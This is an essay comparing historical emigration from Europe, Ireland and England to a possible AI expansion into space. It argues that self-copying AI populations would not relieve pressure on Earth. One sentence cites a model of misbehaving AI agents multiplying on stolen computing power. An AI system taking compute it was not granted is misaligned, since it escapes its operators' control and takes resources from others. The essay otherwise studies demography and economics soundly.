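# Why emigration analogies may fail for AI populations that copy themselves

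## What the emigration analogy claims about AI

The emigration analogy starts from the expectation that AI systems will eventually become numerous enough to compete with people for land, electricity and raw materials. Its supporters argue that an AI population could expand into space, where sunlight and minerals are far more plentiful, which would leave Earth less crowded than it would otherwise be.

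The precedent is the emigration of nearly 60 million Europeans to the Americas between 1850 and 1920. In *Malthusian Migrations*, the economists Blanc and Wacziarg (2024) call emigration an "escape valve" for the countries the migrants left. On their account, better technology raised incomes only temporarily for most of history, because population then grew until incomes fell back towards subsistence. Emigration relieved this population pressure and so sped up the change to modern economic growth.

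In general, a growing population doesn't have to fight over what it has at home if there is open territory outside. "Home" is where the population starts, which for AI is Earth. The "frontier" is any territory or resource outside home that the population can expand into.

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (2015) argued that humans are fit only for a thin shell of air around one small planet, while AIs can live anywhere, so the two have no reason for violence. He wrote that "AI's will leave the Earth, and never look back", and compared their departure with the human departure from the East African Rift Valley. The comparison undermines his argument, because people spread across the world without vacating East Africa. Ethiopia, Kenya and Tanzania, through which the valley runs, hold more than 200 million people today.

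The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a similar prediction in a conference speech. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, he expects AIs to realise that most resources lie in space and not in "our thin film of biosphere", since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

Ugo Bardi makes a fuller argument in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the chatbot Claude. He begins with the ecological rule that two species cannot live indefinitely on the same limiting resource. AIs need land for solar panels and people need it for farming, so the two compete. But a panel in orbit continuously receives 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on Earth. Panels and data centres also need minerals, which are finite, and Bardi expects AIs to use their limited supply where the sunlight is strongest. Most AIs would therefore end up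 in space, and most of Earth's surface would stay with humans.

The argument depends largely on minerals being scarce. Better sunlight is a reason to build solar panels in orbit, but it is a reason to stop building them in the Sahara only if each panel launched means one fewer on the ground. If panel production can keep growing, both places fill with panels. Even Bardi's hopeful account describes only a partial departure. He allows that AIs might go on mining Earth and keep some solar power near the equator, which would leave people in a "mineral-poor environment".

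### Doubling times and full bottles

How much a frontier helps depends heavily on how fast the population grows. A population that grows by a constant percentage each year has a constant doubling time. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives a rule of thumb for calculating it, which is to divide 70 by the yearly percentage. A population growing 5% a year therefore doubles every 14 years and grows eightfold in 42. The growth rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the population would grow if nothing limited it. The capacity, K, which is the largest population that the resources of a place can support, eventually limits this growth.

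Bartlett, a physicist, used bacteria in a bottle to explain what happens when exponential growth meets finite space. One bacterium goes in at 11:00, the number doubles every minute, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is only 3% full, and at 11:59 it is half full. If the bacteria discover three empty bottles at 11:59, the second bottle is full at 12:01 and all four are full at 12:02, so quadrupling the space allows only two more doublings.

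Bartlett was writing about fossil fuels and was concerned with the total supply. For the emigration analogy, the original bottle matters more. It fills at noon, just as it would have without the discovery, and is still full at 12:02. The new bottles let growth continue elsewhere, but the original stays full because the bacteria in it keep dividing.

A growing population fills a larger frontier sooner than one might expect. Thomas Malthus, whose 1798 essay on population is Blanc and Wacziarg's starting point, wrote that the "germs of existence" on Earth could fill "millions of worlds" within a few thousand years, given food and room. A population that had filled one Earth would need about twenty doublings to fill a million more, which would take about 280 years at 5% annual growth.

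The bottle example exaggerates in one respect, since real populations usually grow more slowly as they approach capacity, and capacity itself changes with technology. It also doesn't specify how long a doubling takes. Two extra doublings take a century for a population that grows at 1.4% a year, but only two years for one that doubles every year. The same frontier can therefore delay crowding for much longer for people than for software.

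### Births, departures and copies

Demographers keep track of a population with a simple identity, which the U.S. Census Bureau, in *The Components of Demographic Change*, describes as a "basic accounting system":

change at home = births − deaths − departures + arrivals

The identity holds for anything that can be counted, so it also holds for AI once the unit is clear. The unit here is an instance, meaning one running AI system. A stored file of the system's weights (the numbers that training produces) is not an instance until hardware runs it.

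Two recent models of AI populations use a similar way of counting. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) study how a population of misbehaving agents might grow on stolen computing power, and they count only active systems. Copying weights or acquiring hardware doesn't increase their count until another system is running and can help to add others. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A larger model therefore counts as several instances, and the size of the population measures computing power. This definition is better suited to questions about land and electricity, because one very large system can draw as much power as many small ones.

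| Term | A European country | AI on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Births | Children born there | New instances that start on available hardware |
| Deaths | People who die there | Instances that shut down, lose their hardware or run out of computing budget |
| Departures | People who go abroad to live | Instances that stop running on Earth and continue elsewhere |
| Arrivals | Immigrants | Instances that come from elsewhere to run on hardware on Earth |

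The analogy runs into difficulty over departures. If a hypothetical country of 1,000 people has 30 births, 20 deaths and 15 emigrants in a year, it ends the year with 995 people. If 1,000 AI instances on Earth have the same number of births and deaths, and their operators send 15 copies to computers in orbit, Earth ends the year with 1,010 instances. Orbit has gained 15 arrivals, but Earth has recorded no departures because the originals are still running.

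The departure rate, m, is the share of the home population that leaves each year without also remaining at home. If a population expands only by sending copies, m is zero no matter how many it sends. If some instances do leave, m matters only relative to the regrowth rate, r, because a population that regrows faster than it departs stays close to capacity.

An AI could really leave Earth if an operator transmitted its file, started the copy in orbit and shut down the original. But this would leave a vacant machine on Earth that could run a new instance. "Refilling" here means growth at home that makes up for those who left. It takes at least the years a child needs to grow up in a human population, but only about as long as loading a file on a working computer.

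A more promising possibility for supporters of the analogy is that some AIs that would have been created on Earth are instead created elsewhere. For example, a company might build a data centre in orbit that it would otherwise have built in Arizona. Bardi's argument about scarce minerals is essentially a claim of this kind. The argument depends on the orbital data centre replacing the one in Arizona rather than adding to it.

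### What the European case depended on

Emigration could relieve Europe in the way the analogy requires only if emigrants left, births at home fell, and the frontier was costly to reach. The same conditions can be tested for any population with somewhere to go.

Emigrants who sail from Cork to New York no longer eat in Cork, because a body can only be in one place, whereas software can copy itself to a new place and keep running in the old one.

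Malthus doubted the condition about births. His friend Robert Wilmot-Horton, a politician, wanted to relieve poverty in Britain by sending people to Canada. Malthus replied in 1830 that population "rapidly recovers itself, after any great loss", and he had earlier called emigration "a slight palliative". If births replace the emigrants within a generation, the country ends up as crowded as before.

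Blanc and Wacziarg think that he was wrong about what followed, and they have good evidence that family size drove emigration. In countries where fertility fell, emigration slowed. France, where fertility fell at least a century before it did in the rest of Europe, sent so few emigrants that only about 150,000 residents of the United States in 1920 were French-born. But this evidence is about why people left, and the claim that their leaving relieved the countries behind them rests largely on a theoretical model. It is also hard to separate the effect of emigration from the effect of smaller families. The sociologist Kingsley Davis, as NPTEL's *Population and Society* summarises him, treated emigration, later marriage and birth control as parallel responses to the same fall in death rates. A country that both sent people abroad and had fewer children would have become less crowded, and the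 fall in births could have been the main reason.

Cost is the least intuitive condition because it works in two directions. An expensive crossing keeps people at home, which limits how much relief emigration can give in any year. Blanc and Wacziarg find this in genealogical records. Among Europeans born before 1825, doubling the number of children in a family was associated with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance that a child would die in the New World. Among those born later, the rise was about 4.7 points. Steamships partly explain the difference, since crossing times fell by more than 80% between 1853 and 1900, but fertility also rose and conditions in the Americas improved in the same period.

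Yet an expensive crossing also keeps the frontier from filling quickly. If the crossing were free, a fast-growing population would fill the frontier about as quickly as Bartlett's bacteria fill their three new bottles. A frontier that fills slowly can go on drawing people for generations. Cheaper access therefore increases emigration now, but also brings forward the date when the frontier is as crowded as home.

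Unlike an Irish family's emigration, moving an AI off Earth has two separate costs. Sending the file is cheap, but the machine that runs it is expensive to launch or to build on site. If factories off Earth could one day make these machines from local materials, the AI population there would grow by copying itself and could fill the frontier very quickly without any instance leaving Earth.

### Relief of what, and for whom

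Pressure means competition for a limited resource, measured by the resource's price or by the share left to others. Relief means that pressure at home stays lower than it would have been without the frontier. Earth could become more crowded every year and there would still be relief, as long as it would have become even more crowded without access to space. But if Earth would fill to capacity either way, delaying that by a few years does not count as relief.

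One can measure relief by the size of the population at home, the price of resources, or the share of resources that humans hold, and these measures can disagree. Suppose people use 90 units of electricity and AI uses 10. Supply then doubles to 200, and AI takes all of the increase. The AI population has grown elevenfold. The price of electricity may be unchanged, and people use as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90% to 45%.

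Price seems to be the right measure for day-to-day welfare, since it decides whether a household can pay for heat and food. The share matters for other reasons, such as who has the influence to decide what happens to the next power station or the next valley. Lo and Zhao's model includes something like this, because the effect of AI on human population growth, good or bad, becomes stronger as the number of AI instances per human rises. They assume that relation and do not measure it, and their model does not include geography. Taken at face value, though, it implies that instances in orbit would add to the influence of AI over people even if the number on Earth did not grow.

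The cases also differ in who leaves and who needs relief, and no measure removes that difference. In nineteenth-century Europe, the people who left and the people who stayed belonged to one population. When a brother emigrated, his sister had a better claim to the farm, and if the village filled up again, it was with the children of those who had stayed. In the AI case, the population that grows and might leave is artificial, while the people who need relief are human. An instance's departure does not by itself free its electricity for a household, because the next instance can use it just as well and may be able to pay more.

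European emigration also affected the people who already lived where the emigrants settled. Europeans gained substantially from "the violent subjugation of colonized populations", in the words of Blanc and Wacziarg, quoted in UCLA Anderson Review's *Big Families — and Overall Population Growth — Lead People to Emigrate*. The peoples of the Americas faced the growth of a population to which they did not belong, and in this respect humans facing a growing AI population resemble them more than the Europeans who stayed behind. Supporters of the analogy can fairly point out that the Moon and the asteroids have no inhabitants to displace. But open land elsewhere did not protect the peoples of the Americas, which is one reason some plans for AI expansion into space include a rule that reserves Earth for humans.

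## Ireland and England: what emigration did to the population that stayed

Ireland and England both sent millions of people abroad in the nineteenth century, but Ireland's population shrank while England's grew. The Irish census of 1841 counted about 8.2 million people. By 1851, after the Great Famine, there were 6.6 million, and by 1911 only 4.4 million. Between 1851 and 1911, the population of England and Wales doubled from 17.9 million to 36.1 million. Emigration therefore does not always make a country less crowded, and births do not always make up for the people who leave.

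### Franklin's polyp

The idea that births replace emigrants is older than Malthus. Benjamin Franklin described this refilling in *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, etc*, written in 1751, and in his version it works through marriage. He started from the claim that people marry when they can afford to support a family. In a fully settled country, those without land have to work for others, wages are low, and many people marry late or not at all. When some people leave, others take over their farms and jobs, marry sooner than they would have, and have more children, until the country is as full as before.

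He thought the history of his own time confirmed this. About 80,000 people had crossed the Atlantic to settle in English North America, where more than a million now lived, and yet "perhaps there is not one the fewer in Britain". He asked who could still find the gap left in France by the expulsion of the Protestants, or in Guinea by a century of the slave trade. He concluded that a well-governed nation is like a polyp, a small water animal that regrows after an injury: "take away a Limb, its Place is soon supply'd". With enough room and food, one could make ten whole polyps by cutting up one.

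Franklin also believed that the colonies increased the number of people Britain could support, because colonists bought British manufactures and so gave work to people at home. In a later piece, reprinted in *Essays of Benjamin Franklin*, he wrote that the growth of the colonies "tends to increase the growth of the mother". Trade with the frontier differs from refilling because it raises the number of people the home country can support, rather than returning the population to its old limit.

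Franklin gave weak evidence for his comparison of a nation to a polyp that regrows its lost limbs. He included no population figures for France or Guinea, and he blamed Spain's thin population on "National Pride and Idleness" rather than on the departure of settlers or the expulsion of the Moors. He also had political reasons to like his conclusion, since he wanted Britain to secure more American land and wanted fewer Germans in Pennsylvania. Most importantly, he compared Britain with its own past, not with what it would have been if everyone had stayed.

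### Ireland after the Famine

Ireland is the hardest case for Franklin's argument. Before the Famine it seemed the clearest example of an overpopulated country. Malthus wrote to the economist David Ricardo in 1817 that Ireland's "predominant evil" was a population far above the demand for labour. Brendan Walsh quotes the letter in *Some Irish Population Problems Reconsidered*.

Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845. About a million people died in the Famine and more than a million left, so the fall in population between 1841 and 1851 has two causes of roughly similar size. Measuring the benefits of emigration from a pre-Famine baseline is therefore misleading. The historian Joseph Lee pointed out that the Famine removed the poorest quarter of the population, which raises average income even if no survivor earns more.

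The effects of deaths and emigration are much easier to separate after 1851. Births exceeded deaths in most years, so the later decline came from people leaving. *The Impact of Emigration on Real Wages in Ireland, 1850-1914* (Boyer, Hatton and O'Rourke, 1994) estimates that, at the birth and death rates of the time, the population would have grown by 0.675% a year without emigration. It shrank by 0.661% a year. The difference implies that about 1.3% of the population left each year, roughly twice the rate of natural increase.

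Growing at 0.675% a year, Ireland would have recovered its losses of the 1840s by the mid-1880s. The population was replacing the people it lost, like the regrowing limb in Franklin's analogy, but people left faster than they were replaced. Emigration could outpace growth because human populations grow slowly. A population that doubled every year would have to send away half its members each year to stay the same size.

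Many emigrants were young adults who went on to have children abroad. By 1911 about 1.9 million people born in Ireland, or 30% of everyone born there, were living abroad. The United States alone had another 2.1 million people with two Irish parents and over a million with one.

Marriage also became less common, the opposite of what Franklin would have predicted. *The Vanishing Irish* (1997), by the economic historian Timothy Guinnane, describes how the share of adults who never married rose from about 10% to 25% between the Famine and the First World War. The traditional Malthusian explanation was that poverty made people put off marriage. Guinnane objects that living standards were not falling in these years, and he looks for the reasons in subtler changes in the rural economy. If refilling were automatic, more room and higher wages should have led to earlier marriages.

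Those who did marry continued to have large families. Typically one or two children inherited a farm or married someone who did, and the others could become landless labourers or leave. In *After the Famine*, Hatton and Williamson (1993) found that emigration was highest from counties with low wages, large families and few available smallholdings, and that the emigration rate fell as Irish wages rose relative to wages in the destination countries. To the extent that emigration raised Irish wages, it therefore tended to reduce further emigration.

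Some evidence suggests that births partly replaced the people who left. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda found that in 1911 married couples had more children in Irish counties that had lost more people. He estimated that extra births replaced somewhat less than half of the emigrants. But large families may also have caused emigration in these counties, as Blanc and Wacziarg found elsewhere in Europe. If so, the real rate of replacement was lower than Ó Gráda's estimate.

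### What Irish wages would have been

Boyer and colleagues estimated how much poorer Irish workers would have been if nobody had left after 1851. They first applied the population identity from the previous section to each year from 1851 onwards to calculate how many people there would have been.

Setting emigration to zero and leaving everything else unchanged gives an estimate of 9.8 million people in Ireland in 1911, more than twice the actual number. This assumes that births would have stayed as high without emigration. But emigration may have raised births, so a second estimate lowers the birth rate by half of the emigration rate. This gives 6.5 million, about the same as in 1851. Emigration reduced the 1911 population by 5.4 million in the first estimate and by 2.1 million in the second. If extra births replace half of each year's emigrants, they offset more than half of the population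 loss, because the people born also have children. Boyer and colleagues call such estimates "little more than controlled conjectures".

They then put the additional workers into a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations in which wages, rents and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. The model divides Ireland's economy in 1907–8 into farming, manufacturing and services. Workers can move between town and country with some friction, and the amount of land is fixed.

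The results depend heavily on what happens to capital, meaning machinery, buildings and other equipment. In one case the stock of capital stays at its actual level, so more workers share it. In the other, investors bring in more capital whenever they can earn the world rate of return.

| Ireland in 1907–8 without emigration, compared with actual | Capital fixed, smaller population | Capital fixed, larger population | Capital mobile, smaller population | Capital mobile, larger population |
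|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | +49% | +123% | +49% | +123% |
| Farm wage | −16% | −29% | −6% | −11% |
| Non-farm wage | −19% | −34% | −6% | −11% |
| Income per head | −13% | −25% | −5% | −9% |
| Land rent | +50% | +120% | +39% | +96% |

Without emigration, wages would have been lower in every case, so emigration relieved Irish workers. The mobile-capital figures, which imply a fairly modest effect, seem more plausible to me because Irish savers could easily invest in Britain or overseas.

 

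Investors can bring machines into a crowded country but not land, so without emigration, land rent would have been 39% to 96% higher even with mobile capital. Rent is the closest thing in the model to a direct measure of population pressure, and it shows much more relief than wages do. That relief came at the expense of landowners, who would have received the higher rents.

Other evidence suggests the wage estimate could be too low or too high. When Boyer and colleagues compared yearly farm wages with the male population from 1867 to 1913, a 1% fall in population went with a long-run rise of about 3.2% in wages relative to farm prices. In the general equilibrium model, a similar change in the labour force changes wages by at most a third of 1%. Boyer and colleagues distrust the larger figure, partly because they had no yearly data on the number of farm workers.

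Begley, Geary and Stark (2016), in *Convergence in the pre-1914 Atlantic economy*, argue that the usual wage series cover only a small sample of male workers. Their estimates for all wage earners show Irish pay catching up with British pay more slowly than earlier studies had suggested. The gain that emigration might explain is therefore smaller, though the estimates do not directly test what Irish wages would have been without emigration.

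An older objection is that emigration took away Ireland's ablest people and held back its industry. The model can't test this because the productivity of Irish firms is an input. If capital is mobile, the model implies that Ireland's manufacturing workforce would have been 51% to 130% larger had people stayed. Emigration may have left Ireland with higher wages and a smaller economy.

### Relief that lasts while people keep leaving

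One might think that refilling and relief exclude each other, so that emigration helps only to the extent that births fail to replace the emigrants. Blanc and Wacziarg's theoretical model shows why this is wrong. In the model, the number of children per adult is κy, where y is income and κ measures how strongly people turn income into children. Land is fixed, so a larger population means a lower income. If a share p of each generation emigrates, the population at home is stable when each adult leaves exactly one child there:

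κy(1 − p) = 1, so y = 1 / [κ(1 − p)]

Without emigration, income settles at 1/κ, where each adult has one child. If a fifth of every generation leaves, income settles 25% higher and each adult has 1.25 children, of whom one stays on average. Births per adult rise just enough to replace the emigrants, as Franklin said they would, but the population is smaller than it would be without emigration, so everyone has more land.

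The gain lasts only while people keep leaving. If the frontier closes, all 1.25 children stay, the population grows, and income falls back to 1/κ. The model also assumes that income at the destination never falls, because settlers can always find new land. Under these assumptions, a single wave of departures, however large, gives only temporary relief.

Births in this model always rise with income, so nothing in it would lead to smaller families. It explains how emigration could keep living standards higher while it lasted, but not how a country stops needing emigration, as England did.

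### England's growth and the fall in births

England's population grew about tenfold despite emigration, from 5.5 million in 1750 to 56.5 million in 2020. By then, on Blanc and Wacziarg's figures, about 132 million people worldwide were of English descent, and only 53 million of them lived in England.

Too few people left England, relative to births, to stop its population from growing. The population of England and Wales rose by 14% between 1871 and 1881. The birth rate fell from about 36 per thousand people in the mid-1870s to about 24 just before the First World War, and population growth slowed to 11% between 1901 and 1911. Growth slowed less than the birth rate fell because people were also living longer. Emigration contributed to the slowdown in some decades, especially the 1880s, but earlier emigration had not slowed growth for long while families remained large.

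Still, Franklin's remark that Britain had not one person fewer leaves out a benefit of emigration. Boyer and colleagues report that, in a similar model of Britain, the wages of unskilled urban workers would have been 6.6% lower without emigration between 1871 and 1911 if capital was mobile, and 12.2% lower if it was not. Emigration therefore brought some relief to Britain as well as Ireland, even though Britain's population kept growing.

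The order of events across Europe also suggests that falling births ended emigration. Blanc and Wacziarg date the start of the fall to about 1888 in central Europe and 1913 in southern Europe, and emigration from each region to the United States dropped sharply in the period that followed. They suggest that emigration peaked about twenty years after the first signs of smaller families, which makes sense if most people who left in any given year had been born two decades earlier.

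In *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that Malthus mistook a temporary phase for a permanent law. Malthus was writing when deaths in Britain had begun to fall but births had not, which produces very rapid population growth. Every society that has gone through this phase has done so only once, and births have then fallen too. If that is right, England's growth would have slowed eventually even if no one had emigrated to America.

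Sweden looks more like England than Ireland, because heavy emigration slowed its population growth without reversing it. The population rose from about 3.5 million in 1850 to 5.5 million in 1910, although roughly a million people left for America during that time.

### Whether an outlet delays the fall in births

If smaller families eventually ended population growth, it matters a great deal whether emigration hastened or delayed them. In a 1963 article, Kingsley Davis described emigration, later marriage and birth control as responses to falling death rates. Each of these responses can make the others less necessary. *Reflections on societal change, adjustments, and responses*, a later framework based on Davis's work, therefore treats marriage, births and migration as different ways to close the gap between how well off a family is and how well off it could be.

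Dov Friedlander (1969), in *Demographic Responses And Population Change*, concluded that a community has less reason to limit births when its surplus people can easily move elsewhere, so their moving away can delay the fall in births that would end the population pressure. He compared England with Sweden. England industrialised faster, more people left its countryside, and its rural birth rate fell later.

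The comparison fits Friedlander's argument, but it covers only two countries, which differed in many other ways. The migration he describes was largely to industrial towns, so it reduced crowding in villages but not in the country as a whole. Sweden also had substantial emigration overseas, so it is a poor example of a society forced to solve its problems at home.

Ireland seems to support him more strongly. It had the heaviest emigration and one of the latest falls in family size, and according to the Oxford demographer D. A. Coleman, its fertility did not fall to replacement level until 1991. But Coleman also finds the delay hard to explain with existing theories, and emigration is only one of the things that set Ireland apart. France had small families and few emigrants, as one would expect if the two are alternatives, but the small families came first, so the French case is not evidence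 of how emigration affects births.

There is also evidence that opportunities elsewhere made families smaller. *Migration, Social Change, and the Early Decline in U.S. Fertility* connects the early fall in American births with new opportunities in the cities and the West. These gave young people more reason to leave the family farm, and the share of multigenerational households fell by more than 10% by the end of the nineteenth century. Parents who can't count on a grown son to stay and look after them have less reason to raise many sons and more reason to save.

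Emigrants can also change births at home by passing on what they see abroad. Blanc and Wacziarg find that small families spread earlier to places whose languages were closer to French, and French-speaking Wallonia adopted them well before Flemish-speaking Flanders. Habits of family size evidently spread between people who could talk to each other. France attracted many workers from the rest of Europe, and their letters and visits home were one way for French habits to spread. If so, the effect depends on where emigrants go, since a Belgian in northern France saw small families, while Franklin's colonists married early and had, by his estimate, eight children per marriage.

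Emigration could have had both effects in the same country, easing the pressure on one generation of parents and changing the expectations of the next. Friedlander's comparison makes a delay in rural England plausible but doesn't show how long it would have lasted. The evidence for an acceleration comes mainly from places where leaving undermined the family farm or exposed people to smaller families, and some frontiers may do neither.

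### Births against departures

France shows how much falling births can slow population growth without emigration. It had 24.5 million people in 1750, more than four times as many as England, but by 2020 it had 65 million, not many more than England. Blanc and Wacziarg calculate that it would have had 252 million if it had grown at the English rate. England grew much faster even though far more of its people left. About 70% of the descendants of France's population in 1500 still live in France, compared with 40% for Britain. Industry and trade explain part of England's faster growth, so family size can't account for the whole difference, but the difference is far larger than any plausible effect of emigration.

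In England and Sweden, population growth slowed mainly because births fell, and emigration reduced crowding in the meantime. Ireland is the only country here where emigration was the main cause. That required people to leave at about twice the rate of natural increase for sixty years, while a growing share of those who stayed never married. The fall in births that ended growth elsewhere happened because parents chose to have fewer children, and it is far from obvious that an AI population has any counterpart to that choice.

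## The American frontier: what the cost of getting there did

Malthus argued in a chapter of *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that people kept believing emigration could cure overpopulation only because no country had ever used it enough for people to see it fail. Much of the chapter explains why so few people left.

The people who suffer most from crowding are the poorest, and they can't pay for the voyage, let alone for food until the first harvest. The journey gets easier once a colony exists, but a family still needs money for the ship and to live on until someone finds work. Malthus doubted that governments would pay unless they had some other use for the colony.

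New settlements also often failed. Three attempts in Virginia collapsed, and hunger and disease cut the next group of settlers from 500 to 60 in six months. The survivors were on their way home when they met a relief squadron in Chesapeake Bay. A French expedition landed 12,000 people in Guiana in the rainy season, and only 2,000 came back. Malthus explained such failures by arguing that a colony begins with more people than its land can yet feed. Even rich soil can support almost no one when the first settlers arrive, so until they have cleared and planted enough of it, they depend on supplies from home or their numbers fall.

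Many who could afford to go stayed anyway. A labourer would be leaving his parents and friends for a country he knew mainly from people who might profit by misleading him, and he couldn't count on anyone to pay his way back. Malthus didn't blame him for preferring poverty at home. Even in the years before the American war, when emigration was unusually easy and attractive, the English poor suffered plenty of distress.

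He then imagined Europe without these obstacles, with every government helping people to leave and nothing holding back births. He put the population of Europe outside Russia at 100 million and calculated that in a century it would produce a surplus of 1,100 million, more than the Earth's population by the estimates of the time.

Malthus gave the result but not the calculation. The table reconstructs it from two assumptions he makes elsewhere in his essay, that population doubles every 25 years and that the food supply grows by the same amount in each 25-year period.

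| Years from the start | Population without limits (millions) | People Europe can feed (millions) | Surplus (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 25 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 50 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 75 | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 125 | 3,200 | 600 | 2,600 |
| 150 | 6,400 | 700 | 5,700 |

The last two rows follow his advice to readers who still had doubts, which was to add another 25 or 50 years.

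If people left as soon as food ran short and had children abroad at the same rate, about 600 million of the 1,100 million would emigrate across an ocean during the century, and the other 500 million would be born abroad. Even 600 million is ten times the number of Europeans who went to the Americas between 1850 and 1920. The calculation is not a forecast, though, and Europe's population grew much more slowly than it assumes.

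Malthus accepted that open land could help a great deal for a while. He imagined Britain suddenly gaining a neighbouring tract of rich land as large as the island, where people could buy or rent small farms. Ordinary people would be better off at once, and the rich would start complaining about the price of labour, as he had heard they did in America. Relief would come quickly because there would be no ocean to cross and the soil would be ready to farm. But Malthus expected it to be brief, because people soon fill new land they can easily reach.

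He also recommended emigration from Britain for the conditions of 1816 and 1817, just after the long wars with France. If high demand for labour encourages people to have children for ten or twelve years and then stops, those children still grow up and look for work. The population eventually adjusts, and emigration can relieve some of the distress in the meantime.

### Ships or births

The philosopher William Godwin, whose optimism about society had provoked Malthus to write his essay, published a book-length reply, *Of Population*, in 1820. He gave much the same reasons as Malthus why the poor of Europe didn't all leave for the United States. They loved their birthplaces (in this respect, he wrote, "man is for the most part a vegetable"), and they didn't have the money. Godwin also quoted Samuel Johnson, who toured the Scottish Highlands in 1773 and feared that in some districts the only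 people left would soon be those "too poor to remove themselves".

Malthus cited the United States as proof that births alone could double a population in 25 years, while Godwin thought the country's growth came from immigration. Between the censuses of 1790 and 1810, the population grew by 3.3 million, or about 165,000 a year. Godwin reckoned that 80,000 or 90,000 immigrants a year would account for this, since most were young adults who would go on to have children.

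He had trouble finding evidence of that many emigrants. His best figures, such as an American newspaper's estimate that 6,000 passengers had landed in two weeks of 1818, come from after the relevant period. He also tried to infer emigration from shipping. About 2,000 people a year had sailed to New England in the 1630s, and Britain's merchant shipping had since grown more than twentyfold, so he supposed that Britain alone might now send 43,000 a year. This assumes that emigration grows in proportion to the number of ships. Later estimates put total immigration between the Revolution and 1820 at only about 250,000.

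The census of 1810 counted almost exactly as many free white Americans under sixteen as over, which is a sign of very fast growth. The adults include everyone from sixteen to old age, so unless they die very young, children can match them in number only if each generation is much larger than the last. Godwin mistook the count for proof that each generation was only replacing itself. Malthus was broadly right that America's population had grown through births.

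If Godwin had been right, a frontier would fill only as fast as ships brought people to it, and a high fare would keep it open. But if settlers fill it with their own children, a few thousand people who can afford the fare are enough, and those who couldn't afford it will find the land occupied when fares come down.

James Madison thought that an open frontier could even speed up population growth. In *Population and Emigration* (National Gazette, 1791), he guessed that Americans in thinly settled districts were multiplying faster than those in crowded ones, by a ratio of five to three. If so, the country would grow faster when families left Connecticut for Vermont or Kentucky than if they stayed.

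### The price of a farm

In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner claimed that open land in the West had kept American wages high. As *Closure of the American Frontier* summarises his argument, the West was a "safety valve" because discontented workers could go there and become landowners. Those who stayed would benefit too, since employers had to offer about as much as a worker could earn by farming. Turner started from the 1890 census, which found that a continuous frontier line could no longer be drawn on the map.

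The argument depends on whether workers could afford to go. Danhof (1941), in *Farm-Making Costs and the "Safety Valve"*, collected 31 estimates of the cost of starting a farm from farm journals of the 1850s. The average was over $2,000, not counting the journey. A common labourer earned about a dollar a day, so saving that much would have taken nearly seven years of working 300 days a year and spending nothing.

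Land was a small part of the cost. The federal government sold it for as little as $1.25 an acre, or $200 for a farm of 160 acres. Settlers also had to pay for clearing or ploughing the ground, and for a house, fences, animals and tools. From 1862 the Homestead Act offered 160 acres almost free to people who would live on them for five years, but it did not reduce these other costs. Danhof concluded that many farmers were able to move west because they had a farm in the East to sell.

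In 1815, according to Godwin, the British government offered emigrants to Canada land, a free passage, farm tools and six months' food. About 5,000 people accepted in the first year. The government then withdrew everything except the land because of the expense, yet by Godwin's rough figures just as many people went afterwards. But free land did not always attract settlers. When a Dutch ship bound for Philadelphia stopped at Halifax, Nova Scotia, for provisions, the authorities offered the passengers 10,000 acres and farm tools to stay, and they refused.

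Danhof's average probably overstates what a determined settler needed. A poor family could rent land, or buy a small plot and earn wages from neighbours while improving it. Census records also show that poorer people did move. Historians traced more than 5,000 men from 1850 to 1870 and found that a substantial number, particularly unskilled workers, went from towns to the frontier and became considerably wealthier. The rate of migration and the gains seem to have fallen during the 1860s, which fits a frontier that was filling up, though the Civil War makes that decade hard to interpret.

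Turner's defenders can add that a worker in Boston might gain from the frontier without moving there, because a farmer's son who went to Iowa did not compete for jobs in Boston.

The frontier was most rewarding for those who arrived early. In *Economic and Geographic Mobility on the Farming Frontier* (1989), David Galenson and Clayne Pope studied Appanoose County, Iowa, between 1850 and 1870. Wealth in the county grew considerably faster than the national average, and early arrivals were substantially richer than later ones. Presumably they had taken the best land and then gained as its price rose. If so, part of their advantage came at the expense of later arrivals.

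*In Support of the Turner Hypothesis for the 19th Century American West* (2018) reports that nutrition on the Central Plains improved in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. This counts against the view that settlers there lacked the skills to succeed. Better nutrition among settlers in Kansas is evidence that the frontier was good for the people who reached it, but it doesn't show that the frontier eased conditions for anyone in the East.

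The East didn't empty. The population of Massachusetts nearly tripled between 1850 and 1900, partly because European immigrants came to work in its mills. Vermont, which sent many people west and attracted few, grew by less than 10%. A place can therefore refill through immigration as well as births, because good jobs attract people from elsewhere to replace those who leave.

### Who paid to open the land

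Danhof's $2,000 leaves out the greatest harm of settling the American frontier, which was to the people who already lived there. Malthus did consider such harm. He condemned the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and thought the people the Spaniards destroyed were better than their destroyers. Godwin pointed out that the nations along the Missouri grew corn on good soil, although Europeans usually thought of North America's peoples as wandering hunters.

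Settlers could start a farm for $2,000 because they didn't pay the full cost of making the land available. American taxpayers bought France's claim to Louisiana for $15 million in 1803 and paid for the army that protected the settlers. Native nations lost the land, which the United States took by war or through treaties that it often forced on them. Under the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the government drove tens of thousands of people out of the South-East, and by a common estimate about 4,000 Cherokee died as a result. It later gave railway companies some 130 million acres to subsidize lines that brought in more settlers. If settlers had needed to pay a price that the inhabitants would freely accept, fewer could have afforded to go, and the frontier would have filled more slowly.

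The founders of South Australia tried to bring settlers in quickly while slowing their spread across the land. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who devised the plan, wanted the government to sell land at a price high enough that a labourer would have to work for several years before buying a farm. The proceeds would pay for more labourers to come from Britain.

### Cheap and expensive crossings

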